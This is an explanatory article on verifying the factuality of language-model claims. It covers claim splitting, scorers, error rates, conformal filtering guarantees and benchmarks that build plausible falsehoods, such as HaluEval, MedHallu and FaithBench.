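# Can factuality verification methods distinguish true claims from plausible falsehoods?

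## What does it mean to verify a model's claims?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false statements as fluently as true ones. A long answer is rarely entirely wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in the biographies they collected from ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed information supported by Wikipedia with information that was not. A single verdict on such an answer, or even on one mixed sentence, does not show which parts are true. Researchers therefore usually split the answer into claims, short statements that can each be true or false on their own, and check each claim separately.

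A verifier consists of a scorer and a rule. The scorer gives each claim a number, which should be higher when the claim is true, and the rule accepts or rejects the claim based on that number. An application can use a verifier to delete suspect claims before a reader sees them, or just to flag them. False claims are common. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies from five models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model.

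### One biography, three claims

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Gustave Eiffel and gets this (invented) answer: "Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon. He oversaw the construction of the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1887." A verifier would start from three claims:

1. Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon.
2. Gustave Eiffel oversaw the construction of the Eiffel Tower.
3. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887.

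A verification method also needs a reference, the text it checks claims against. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a two-sentence text about Eiffel as an example in one of its prompts, and we can use it as the reference here. The first sentence is "Gustave Eiffel oversaw the construction of the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889", and the second credits him with the design.

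Claim 2 repeats the reference almost word for word, so a working verifier accepts it. Claim 3 contradicts the reference, so the verifier should reject it. Claim 3 is a plausible falsehood because it fits the question and the reference in topic, form and style, and only one digit is wrong. Models make errors like this without being asked to. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, an assistant with a search engine attached, wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, while Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020.

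When a text is split into claims, pronouns such as "he" and "which" have to be replaced with what they refer to, because a claim that reads "It opened in 1887" could be about anything. Chen and colleagues instruct their splitting model to avoid pronouns, name every subject and make each claim independent of the rest. Examples and hypotheticals should not become claims, because counting them could penalise a model unfairly, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out.

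The splitter is itself a language model, so it may correct an error while extracting a claim. If the answer gives the wrong year for the tower's opening and the splitter writes 1889, the verifier checks the corrected claim and misses the error in the answer. To guard against this, the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires an exact copy of every claim, however implausible or contradictory. *TriQua* (2026) lists lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning as the typical faults of splitting. Even perfect splitting would not expose errors in how claims fit together. For example, a biography can blend two people, with every claim true of one or the other. The procedure in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) therefore sorts claims by the person they describe before verifying them.

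The share of a text graded correct depends heavily on the unit being graded. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies twice and found that 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers dropped subjective claims but kept subjective sentences. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat the way text is split as part of the measurement for this reason, and warn that results from different splitting policies are not interchangeable.

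### True, or supported?

The remaining claim, that Eiffel was born in Dijon, is true, but the reference does not mention it. Belikova and Rykov distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is support from a given source. A source can support a claim, contradict it or, as with the Dijon claim, leave it undetermined.

A verifier that can only accept or reject claims must do one or the other even when the evidence does not settle whether a claim is true. Chen and colleagues label a claim false if it is ambiguous or if the reference does not support it well. One example in their labelling prompt is the claim that Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*, founded the Michael Scott Paper Company. This is true in the show, but the reference text mentions only his job at another paper company, so the prescribed label is "false".

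A source can also support a false claim. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage that said the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia showed one award, and they judged the table right. A verifier given only the passage would correctly label the claim as supported, even though it is false. The verdict can even depend on which page is checked. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own article does not, and an annotator marked the claim as unsupported.

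Min and colleagues define their measure as the share of claims that a chosen source supports, because they hold that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. This is practical, since anyone can consult the source. However, a true claim may be labeled "false" because the source omits it.

People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim, even when they can read the source. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label the same 200 claims, and the students agreed on 73%. The researchers' model labeller, gpt-5-nano, agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77%, which they take as evidence that it labels as well as a person. That seems fair, but the students' disagreement also means that no verifier could agree with both of them on more than 73% of those claims. Min and colleagues' paid annotators agreed with each other more often, 88% to 96% of the time, on text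 from older models. A gap of a few points between two verifiers may mostly reflect who labelled the claims.

### Where the score comes from

An entailment model is a classifier trained to tell whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. The verifier gives it the reference and the claim, and uses the model's probability that the reference supports the claim as the score. Chen and colleagues used two entailment models, with 184 million and 356 million parameters, which is small for language models.

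Another method is to ask a language model directly. Chen and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 1, with or without the reference in the prompt. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) write in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that models rating their own answers this way can often predict better than chance whether those answers are correct.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree requires no reference. In the simplest version that Bouchard and colleagues tested, the model answers the same prompt ten more times. An entailment model then estimates the probability that each answer supports a claim, and the claim's score is the average of these probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead turned each of 150 claims about 21 people into a question and measured how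 much the model's new answers differed in meaning.

The last source is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations recorded from true and false statements, then use it to classify new statements. This requires access to the model's internals, and Belikova and Rykov note that such signals are often specific to one architecture, layer or version.

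### Counting the mistakes

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of true claims it rejects. For filters that delete rejected claims, researchers often report power, the average share of true claims the filter keeps. When calculated over all claims pooled together, power equals one minus the false rejection rate.

All of these change with the cut-off. A stricter one lets fewer false claims through but rejects more true ones. To compare scorers without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1, and a scorer at 0.80 puts one in five such pairs in the wrong order. Across the five models, Bouchard and colleagues' best scorers reached 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 to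 0.72 on a second set of questions, about science and geography.

Researchers use the term "false positive rate" in opposite senses. Chen and colleagues count an accepted claim as a positive, so their false positive rate is the false acceptance rate. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, looks for hallucinations in whole answers and counts a flagged answer as a positive. The false positive rate there is a false rejection rate, the share of faithful answers flagged as hallucinations. Sinha reports the other error through "coverage", the share of hallucinations caught. One of the paper's main results is that GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, had a 7% false positive rate and 67% coverage, so it wrongly rejected 7% of the faithful answers and missed a third of the hallucinations. In Chen and colleagues' sense, a 7% false positive rate would mean that the judge missed only 7% of the hallucinations.

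Neither error rate gives a reader the thing they probably most want to know, which is how much of the remaining text is false. That depends on how much was false to begin with. Take a verifier that accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. If 10 claims in 100 are false, it keeps 81 true claims and 2 false ones, and 2.4% of what remains is false. If 50 in 100 are false, it keeps 45 true and 10 false, and the figure is 18%. The verifier has not changed at all. In general, with a share $q$ of false claims, a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$, the false share of what remains is

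$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)(1-r)}$$

At the 28% of false claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, this comes to about 8%.

Those error rates are somewhat optimistic, at least for scorers that work without a reference. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to roughly 90%. Out of every 100 claims, the filter kept about 45 true ones and 5 false ones. It therefore accepted around 18% of the false claims, close to the rate for the verifier in the example, but rejected more than a third of the true ones.

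Small error rates also add up over a long answer. The responses in that study contained about 25 claims each. If errors were independent (they probably aren't), the example verifier would leave at least one false claim in 40% of such answers when 10% of claims start out false, and in 93% when half do. This problem motivates conformal filtering, which sets the threshold so that a chosen share of answers contain no false claims.

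### Odd falsehoods and plausible ones

A false acceptance rate also depends on which falsehoods the test includes. Sinha's detector combined an entailment model, word-level overlap with the source, and the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together). Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations and ran the detector on two kinds of false answer.

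For the first kind, Sinha took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and paired each with the answer to a different question on a related topic. The detector's suspicion scores averaged 0.49 for these answers and 0.11 for the faithful ones, with no overlap, so it raised no false alarms. The second kind came from HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers that ChatGPT wrote, with subtle errors that keep to the topic and style of a correct answer. The scores averaged 0.33 for these and 0.30 for the faithful answers. To catch 95% of the false answers, the detector had to flag every faithful one.

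Sinha presents this as a contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic too, which looks right, since its makers generated the false answers on purpose and then filtered them. The two tests therefore differ in how plausible their falsehoods are. A swapped answer does not fit its source passage, and a scorer can detect that mismatch without assessing whether the answer is true. In Eiffel's biography, such a scorer would probably flag the true sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and miss the false sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887".

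## How does conformal filtering turn claim scores into a guarantee?

Scores alone don't determine how strict a filter should be, because a score of 0.8 from one scorer may go with far more errors than the same score from another. A cut-off that works on short answers may also fail on long ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed choosing the cut-off from labelled examples. The user picks a tolerated error rate, α. If α is 0.2, the method finds a cut-off at which at least 80% of filtered answers should contain no false claims. The method adapts conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that attaches error rates to the output of any predictor.

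### Setting the threshold

The method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of $n$ questions with labelled answers. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each calibration question, and a splitter divides each answer into claims.
2. A person or a model labels every claim true or false, and the scorer gives every claim a score.
3. Each question gets a candidate threshold, the lowest cut-off at which all the claims scoring above it are true.
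4. The $n$ candidate thresholds are sorted from lowest to highest, and the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ becomes the threshold for all future answers. (The brackets mean "round up".)
5. When a new answer arrives, the filter splits it, scores its claims and deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold.
6. A language model merges the remaining claims into readable text.

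A question's candidate threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, which is the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If the answer has no false claims, the candidate threshold is the lowest possible score, because nothing needs deleting.

Papers usually describe step 4 as taking the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil / n$ quantile of the candidate thresholds. The resulting guarantee is

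$$P(\text{every kept claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Some papers score uncertainty instead of confidence, which reverses the inequality in step 5. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps the claims that score at or below the threshold.

### Nine calibration questions

Suppose the Eiffel biography is one of nine calibration answers. A scorer gives 0.95 to the claim that he oversaw the tower's construction, 0.45 to the claim that he was born in Dijon, and 0.70 to the claim that the tower opened in 1887 (all invented scores). Only the last claim is false, so this answer's candidate threshold is 0.70. The candidate thresholds for all nine answers, in ascending order, are 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

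For α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70. For α = 0.1, the position is 9 and the threshold is 0.90. The last column below shows the result of applying each threshold to a new answer whose five claims score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30.

| α | Position in the list | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.70 | 3 |
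| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | none | 0 |

The last row requires the tenth of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the only safe filter deletes every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore state their theorem only for α of at least $1/(n+1)$. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled questions, and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

A single label can change the threshold substantially. Suppose the labeller marks the Dijon claim "false" because the reference does not mention it. This changes nothing if the claim's score is 0.45. But if the scorer had given it 0.92, the candidate threshold for the question would rise from 0.70 to 0.92, the eighth value in the list would become 0.90, and the filter for α = 0.2 would keep one claim of the new answer instead of three. The guarantee covers only whether the labeller would accept every kept claim, not whether the labeller is right.

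### Why a bad scorer keeps the guarantee

A new question also has a candidate threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer. The filtered answer contains no false claims if this value is no higher than the threshold in use. In the example with α = 0.2, the filter therefore succeeds whenever the new question's value is no higher than the eighth of the nine calibration values.

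Suppose we rank the new question together with the nine old ones by candidate threshold. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The filter succeeds if the new question has one of the lowest eight ranks, so the probability of success is 8 in 10. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, the success rate exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, so the filter is not much stricter than it has to be.

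The "equally likely" step relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration and test questions together would not change their joint distribution. Drawing both sets at random from the same pool and treating them identically is enough to satisfy it. Using a different model to write the new answers, or a different mix of questions, can break the assumption, because the new questions may then tend to have higher candidate thresholds than the old ones. Chen and colleagues deliberately broke it by inserting plausible falsehoods into the test answers, and success rates fell below the target.

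The argument does not require accurate scores. It uses only the ranks of the candidate thresholds, and these can be ranked even if the scorer ignores the truth completely. But with a poor scorer, the filter may have to delete most of each answer to meet the guarantee. Suppose each answer has 25 claims, 7 of them false, which is roughly what Bouchard and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, and each claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. The highest of the seven false claims' scores exceeds 0.97 in about a fifth of answers, so with plenty of calibration questions the threshold for α = 0.2 would be about 0.97. The filter would then delete about 97% of the claims, regardless of whether they were true.

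About 45% of those answers would come out empty. Researchers check the guarantee by measuring empirical factuality, the share of filtered outputs with no false claims, so an empty output counts as a success. In this example, empirical factuality is 80%, as promised, but only about 64% of the non-empty outputs are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the non-empty rate, the share of outputs that keep at least one claim.

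A perfect scorer would delete only the false claims. A real scorer can be good on average and still delete many true claims, because the candidate threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claim. One high-scoring false claim per answer is enough to raise the threshold, however well the scorer ranks the other claims. Plausible falsehoods are the most likely to get such high scores.

### The first results, from 2024

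Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that survived filtering. They took 50 questions from each of three datasets: requests for biographies, search queries from Natural Questions, and competition problems from MATH. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and claims they could not verify as false.

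They compared several scorers, including random scores and GPT-4's stated confidence. The most promising was a frequency score, which counted how many of five additional GPT-4 answers to the same question contained the claim.

Before filtering, about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering with the frequency score raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions and MATH, about three quarters of the answers were already free of false claims. Filtering raised each share by roughly 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

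The filtered answers were shorter and vaguer, but mostly still usable. GPT-4 had described Zamfir Arbore as a historian, an exile and a member of the National Liberal Party. The filtered answer described him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933. In a problem about powers of the imaginary unit $i$, GPT-4 wrongly simplified $i^{-25}$ to $i$ (it equals $-i$). The filter deleted that step, so the reader had to finish the calculation.

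To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, empirical factuality followed the target closely, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Because the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, someone who calibrates once on 25 questions may get a filter that succeeds noticeably less often than the target rate. This variation shrinks with more calibration questions. For α = 0.2, the standard deviation of the true success rate should be about 12 points with nine questions and about 1 point with 1,000, if candidate thresholds rarely tie.

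These figures are dated because GPT-4 is several generations old, and later tests of the same method were less encouraging. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied it to stored answers, mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with a target of 80%. The method met the target but kept only 6% of the claims in medical answers and 2% in biographies. The answers, labels and scores all differed from those used in 2024, so it is hard to tell which explains the gap.

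Noh and colleagues partly blame the method's reliance on the highest-scoring false claim. Their alternative multiplies an answer's claim scores together, from highest to lowest, and stops before the product falls below a calibrated threshold. With scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the running products are 0.95, 0.855 and 0.684, so a threshold of 0.70 keeps the first two claims. A small random adjustment at the boundary sometimes lets one more claim through. This version kept 71% of the medical claims and 43% of the biographical ones at the same target. It also combined scores from three language models and used separate thresholds for different groups of questions, so these results can't be attributed to the product rule alone.

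### An average can hide a bad group

The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each question. Suppose four fifths of users' questions are easy and the filter succeeds on 90% of them, while one fifth are hard and it succeeds on 40%. It succeeds on 80% overall, so an 80% guarantee holds, but a user who asks only hard questions gets a false claim in 60% of answers.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found this pattern in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people and grouped the people by how many views their Wikipedia articles received in January 2023. With a single threshold, the filtered biographies were substantially less reliable for people with few views, about whom the model probably had little training data. Because the scores were weak, the researchers counted a biography as a success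 if it kept no more than three false claims.

Noh and colleagues found a similar gap when they allowed no false claims. With a target of 80%, the single threshold succeeded on 85% of biographies for people with the most-viewed articles and 74% for people with the least-viewed. On medical questions, it succeeded 80% of the time overall but 73% of the time on the answers most at risk of containing false claims. An even lower success rate in a small group can go unnoticed. People whose articles drew fewer than 100 views made up 1.5% of Cherian and colleagues' data, so a filter that failed on every one of them would lower the overall success rate by at most 1.5 points.

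Cherian and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a function of the question's features, which can set a higher bar for an obscure person than for a famous one. They fit this function to the candidate thresholds by quantile regression, which minimises the loss

$$\ell_\alpha(r) = (1-\alpha)\max(r,0) + \alpha\max(-r,0)$$

where $r$ is a question's candidate threshold minus the fitted value. For α = 0.1, setting the bar too low costs nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount, so the fitted function ends up above about 90% of the candidate thresholds. If the function also contains an indicator for each group, the success rate is $1-\alpha$ within every group, as well as overall. The researchers have to choose the groups in advance. Earlier work had proved that a guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, unless the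 filter is so cautious as to be useless.

The drawback of equal reliability is that the new filter kept fewer claims about rarely viewed people and more about popular ones, so the people the model writes about least accurately also get the shortest biographies.

The researchers made two further changes to keep more of the text. First, they combined several existing scores into one, adjusting the weights to maximise the number of claims kept. With α = 0.1, this raised the share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39%.

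The second was to let the error rate vary from one question to the next. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer. The adaptive method kept almost all of it but lowered the stated probability that it contained no false claims to 63%. In tests on medical questions these probabilities were accurate, so an answer labelled "63%" was free of false claims about 63% of the time. Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes uses need a fixed error rate. I think the difficulty is that the adaptive method tells users how risky an answer is but leaves them to decide what to do with a medical answer that has a 37% chance of containing an error.

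The medical labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. Another language model had written many of those reference answers, and only 201 questions had gold-standard answers from physicians.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also replaces the global threshold with one that depends on features of the question, and reports more even reliability across subgroups.

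### Filtering answers written from retrieved text

Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. Feng, Sui and colleagues introduced Conformal-RAG in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025). It keeps Mohri and Hashimoto's calibration procedure but scores claims by their similarity to the retrieved text.

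For each document, Conformal-RAG multiplies two embedding similarities, one between the question and the document and one between the claim and the document. The claim's score is the highest of these products, or zero if they are all negative. A claim therefore scores well when it closely resembles a document that is also close to the question.

GPT-4o labels the calibration claims using a known correct answer and the retrieved documents. This saves much human work, but the guarantee assumes that the labels are correct. To make the guarantee hold within each group of questions, Feng and colleagues compute a separate threshold from that group's calibration questions. They consider Cherian and colleagues' regression nearly impractical because it has to be rerun for every new question. Separate thresholds are much simpler, but each group needs enough labelled questions, and the system has to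 know which group a new question belongs to.

On biographies, with a target of 85% of answers free of false claims, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims, while a baseline that used the language model's own confidence removed 86.8%. Both met the target. Conformal-RAG removed fewer partly because models make fewer false claims when they have documents to work from. If more than 85% of answers are already free of false claims, the threshold drops to the lowest possible score and the filter removes almost nothing.

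The similarity score measures relevance at least as much as truth. One user asked how soon after a cocktail it is safe to take Tylenol, and the answer included the true claim that there is no exact waiting time for the body to process alcohol. This claim scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter deleted it. Feng and colleagues see the deletion as an advantage, since the claim did not help answer the question.

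Like Sinha's detector, this score should be poor at separating plausible falsehoods from true claims, since a wrong date probably hardly changes a claim's similarity to the passage. The guarantee would still hold if such errors were as common in the calibration answers as in new ones, because the false dates would raise the candidate thresholds. But the filter would then delete many of the true claims that score as highly as the false ones.

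## How are plausible falsehoods made for a test?

To measure a false acceptance rate, researchers need claims they know are false. Collecting these from real answers is slow because someone has to check every claim, so many tests use manufactured falsehoods instead. Some methods use the first falsehood produced. Others discard falsehoods that are easy to detect, which makes the test harder but can also distort its results.

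Suppose a test needs a false answer to the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", and the reference gives the year as 1889.

### Swapping and rewriting

The easiest way to make a wrong answer is to take the answer to a different question, as Sinha did with Natural Questions. A question about the Eiffel Tower might be paired with "The Statue of Liberty was dedicated in 1886", which is easy to reject because it doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower.

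Asking a language model for a false variant of a true claim removes that clue. The model might first produce "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1925", which has the right topic and form but a date that is decades too late.

Chen and colleagues prompt gpt-5-nano to turn true claims into plausible falsehoods. They give it the question, the reference, the true claim, and separate lists of earlier attempts that worked and that failed. The model must write one sentence that answers the question and looks plausible, for instance because a date is slightly off, but that the reference contradicts or does not support. It must also explain why someone might believe the sentence. In one of the prompt's examples, "Canberra" becomes "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because people often assume that the largest city is the capital.

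The new claim must not repeat or paraphrase anything on either list. Without this rule, a model would probably keep offering the same wrong date. An attempt succeeds if the model then judges that it could plausibly have produced the claim itself. Otherwise, the researchers request another claim.

### Keeping the better of two: HaluEval

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) added a selection step. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one from a single long prompt and one from instructions given piece by piece in a conversation. It received the right answer, some background text and examples of four kinds of error: contradicting the text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion the text does not support. The false answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one.

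ChatGPT then chose between its two false answers. It was given examples where a right answer ("U.S. Highway 60") beat a false one ("U.S. Highway 70"), then told to pick the "best and correct answer" from the false pair. Given the years 1925 and 1900 for the Eiffel Tower, it would presumably choose 1900, which is closer to the truth and was also the year of a world's fair in Paris.

Li and colleagues made 10,000 false items for each of three tasks: answering questions, continuing a dialogue and summarising news. They also had people label 5,000 real ChatGPT responses, of which 977 contained hallucinations.

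In the detection test, each model received either the true or the false version of an item, chosen at random, so guessing would be right about half the time. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, was right on 63% of the question-answering items, 72% of the dialogues and 59% of the summaries. Claude 2 did best on questions, with 70%. Alpaca, a small open model, got only 7% right, so far below guessing that it probably often failed to give a usable verdict.

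These accuracies combine two kinds of error, accepting false answers and rejecting true ones. ChatGPT accepted 3,109 false answers in the question-answering set. If half of the 10,000 answers it saw were false, it accepted about 62% of the false answers and rejected about 13% of the true ones. In dialogue, the same calculation gives about 18% and 37%, so there it rejected true responses more often than it accepted false ones.

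Adding facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's accuracy on questions from 63% to 77%, but on dialogue only from 72% to 74%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on questions to 60%. When Li and colleagues showed it the right answer alongside the false one, accuracy fell to 49%, which they attribute to how similar the two answers were. The selection step may also have contributed, because ChatGPT had already picked each of these false answers as the better of two in a very similar prompt.

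Later models have long replaced all of these, so the scores are of historical interest. But harder tests are still based on generating several falsehoods and keeping the most convincing one.

### Trying again until a model is fooled: MedHallu

Instead of choosing once between two candidates, researchers can keep generating until a candidate fools a checking model. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, did this for 10,000 medical questions. The questions came from PubMedQA, a collection built from abstracts of biomedical papers. Experts had annotated 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 had machine-made labels. The procedure has five steps:

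1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reads the question, the correct answer and the relevant passage. It writes a false answer whose length is within 10% of the correct answer's.
2. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) each compare the false answer with the correct one, without seeing the passage, and pick the one that seems more accurate. The false answer passes if it fools at least one of them.
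3. An entailment model checks that the false answer does not mean the same as the correct one.
4. If an answer fails either check, GPT-4o mini writes feedback on what gave it away, and Qwen2.5-14B tries again, for up to five attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, the researchers keep the one most similar to the correct answer.

The length limit closes off a shortcut. If false answers tended to be longer, a detector could score well by flagging long answers.

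For the Eiffel Tower, the first false date might be 1925. If none of the three checking models picks it over the true date, 1889, the feedback could be that Eiffel was dead by then. The next attempt might be 1900, and the third 1887, the year construction began. If one of the models picks 1887 over 1889, that answer goes into the test.

Pandit and colleagues grade each answer by how many of the three models it fooled: "hard" for all three, "medium" for two and "easy" for one. In one passage, they say that an answer must fool a majority to be kept, but then the "easy" grade would make little sense. Answers from step 5 also count as easy, so this grade includes some answers that may have fooled none of the models.

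They then asked 14 models to judge single answers, with and without the passage. They report F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged answers that really are false, with recall $R$, the share of false answers that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the F1 scores for seven of the models, including the one that wrote the false answers and the three that checked them.

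| Model | Role in making the test | Easy, no passage | Medium, no passage | Hard, no passage | Easy, with passage | Medium, with passage | Hard, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | writer | 0.773 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.935 | 0.856 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o mini | checker | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.761 |
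| Qwen2.5-7B | checker | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.923 | 0.832 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | checker | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.880 | 0.796 | 0.722 |
| UltraMedical (Llama-3.1-8B trained on medicine) | none | 0.747 | 0.596 | 0.524 | 0.832 | 0.777 | 0.718 |

If half the answers are false, as the reported precisions suggest, a detector that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Without the passage, every model in the table, including GPT-4o, has an F1 below 0.67 on hard answers.

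F1 can favour a detector that flags answers indiscriminately over a selective one. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of the model that wrote the answers, had an overall F1 of 0.606, against 0.515 for Gemma-2-9B. Pandit and colleagues conclude that size does not necessarily help. But Qwen2.5-3B's precision was 0.495, no better than flagging answers at random, while Gemma-2-9B's was 0.740. Gemma-2-9B had a lower F1 because it flagged far fewer answers.

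If true and false answers were equally common, GPT-4o's overall F1 and precision imply that it accepted about 25% of the false answers and rejected about 29% of the true ones without the passage. With the passage, these rates fell to about 13% and 12%. GPT-4o mini accepted half of the false answers without the passage and about 14% with it.

The passage raised the overall score of every model except OpenBioLLM, a medical model whose F1 fell from 0.484 to 0.424. It also narrowed the gap between easy and hard answers. This is expected, because the checking models had graded the answers without the passage, and hard answers were hard in large part because the models lacked the relevant facts.

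Pandit and colleagues also tried letting models answer "not sure". Without the passage, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but the model gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers.

To see what makes a falsehood convincing, researchers generated 50 candidates for each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Candidates in the same group tended to either all fool the checking models or all fail, so meaning seems to matter more than wording. The groups that fooled the models were slightly closer to the correct answer, with an average embedding similarity of 0.715, compared with 0.696 for the groups that failed.

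### Selecting real errors: FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from difficult summaries that models had written without being asked to say anything false. They started with summaries that ten language models had written for a public leaderboard, and kept passages for which five popular detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they discarded noisy passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then labelled the unsupported parts.

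The errors are natural in that no prompt requested them, although some of the passages were designed to provoke mistakes. One passage describes the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then an album of the same name by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on the album.

In this design, researchers first select summaries on which the detectors disagree and then determine which ones contain errors, so the test also includes faithful summaries that some detectors wrongly reject. The drawbacks are that the work requires human labour and that the labels on hard cases are less certain. In the first round of labelling, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and it improved only after they discussed their disagreements.

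Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 50%. The 12 detectors they tested scored between 45% and 58%.

### When the "false" claim is true

A model asked to write a false claim may write a true one. Chen and colleagues' prompt allows claims that the reference doesn't support, even if they are true. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened for a world's fair in Paris" is true, but would qualify if the reference gives only the year. One of the prompt's examples changes "Gustave Eiffel designed the Eiffel Tower" to "Stephen Sauvestre designed the Eiffel Tower", and describes Sauvestre as an architect associated with the tower. If he contributed to the design, the new claim is at least partly true. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate check that the rewritten claims are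 false.

MedHallu does have a correctness check, but it tests for something weaker than falsehood. The entailment model estimates how strongly the new answer $H$ implies the correct answer $G$, and how strongly $G$ implies $H$. The answer passes if the smaller of the two values is below 0.75:

$$\min\big(\text{NLI}(H \to G),\ \text{NLI}(G \to H)\big) < 0.75$$

This removes paraphrases but not "The Eiffel Tower opened in the nineteenth century", which follows from the correct answer but does not imply it. The smaller value would be low, so the true statement would pass as a falsehood. Step 5 adds another risk, since the failed attempt most similar to the correct answer may have failed because it was a paraphrase.

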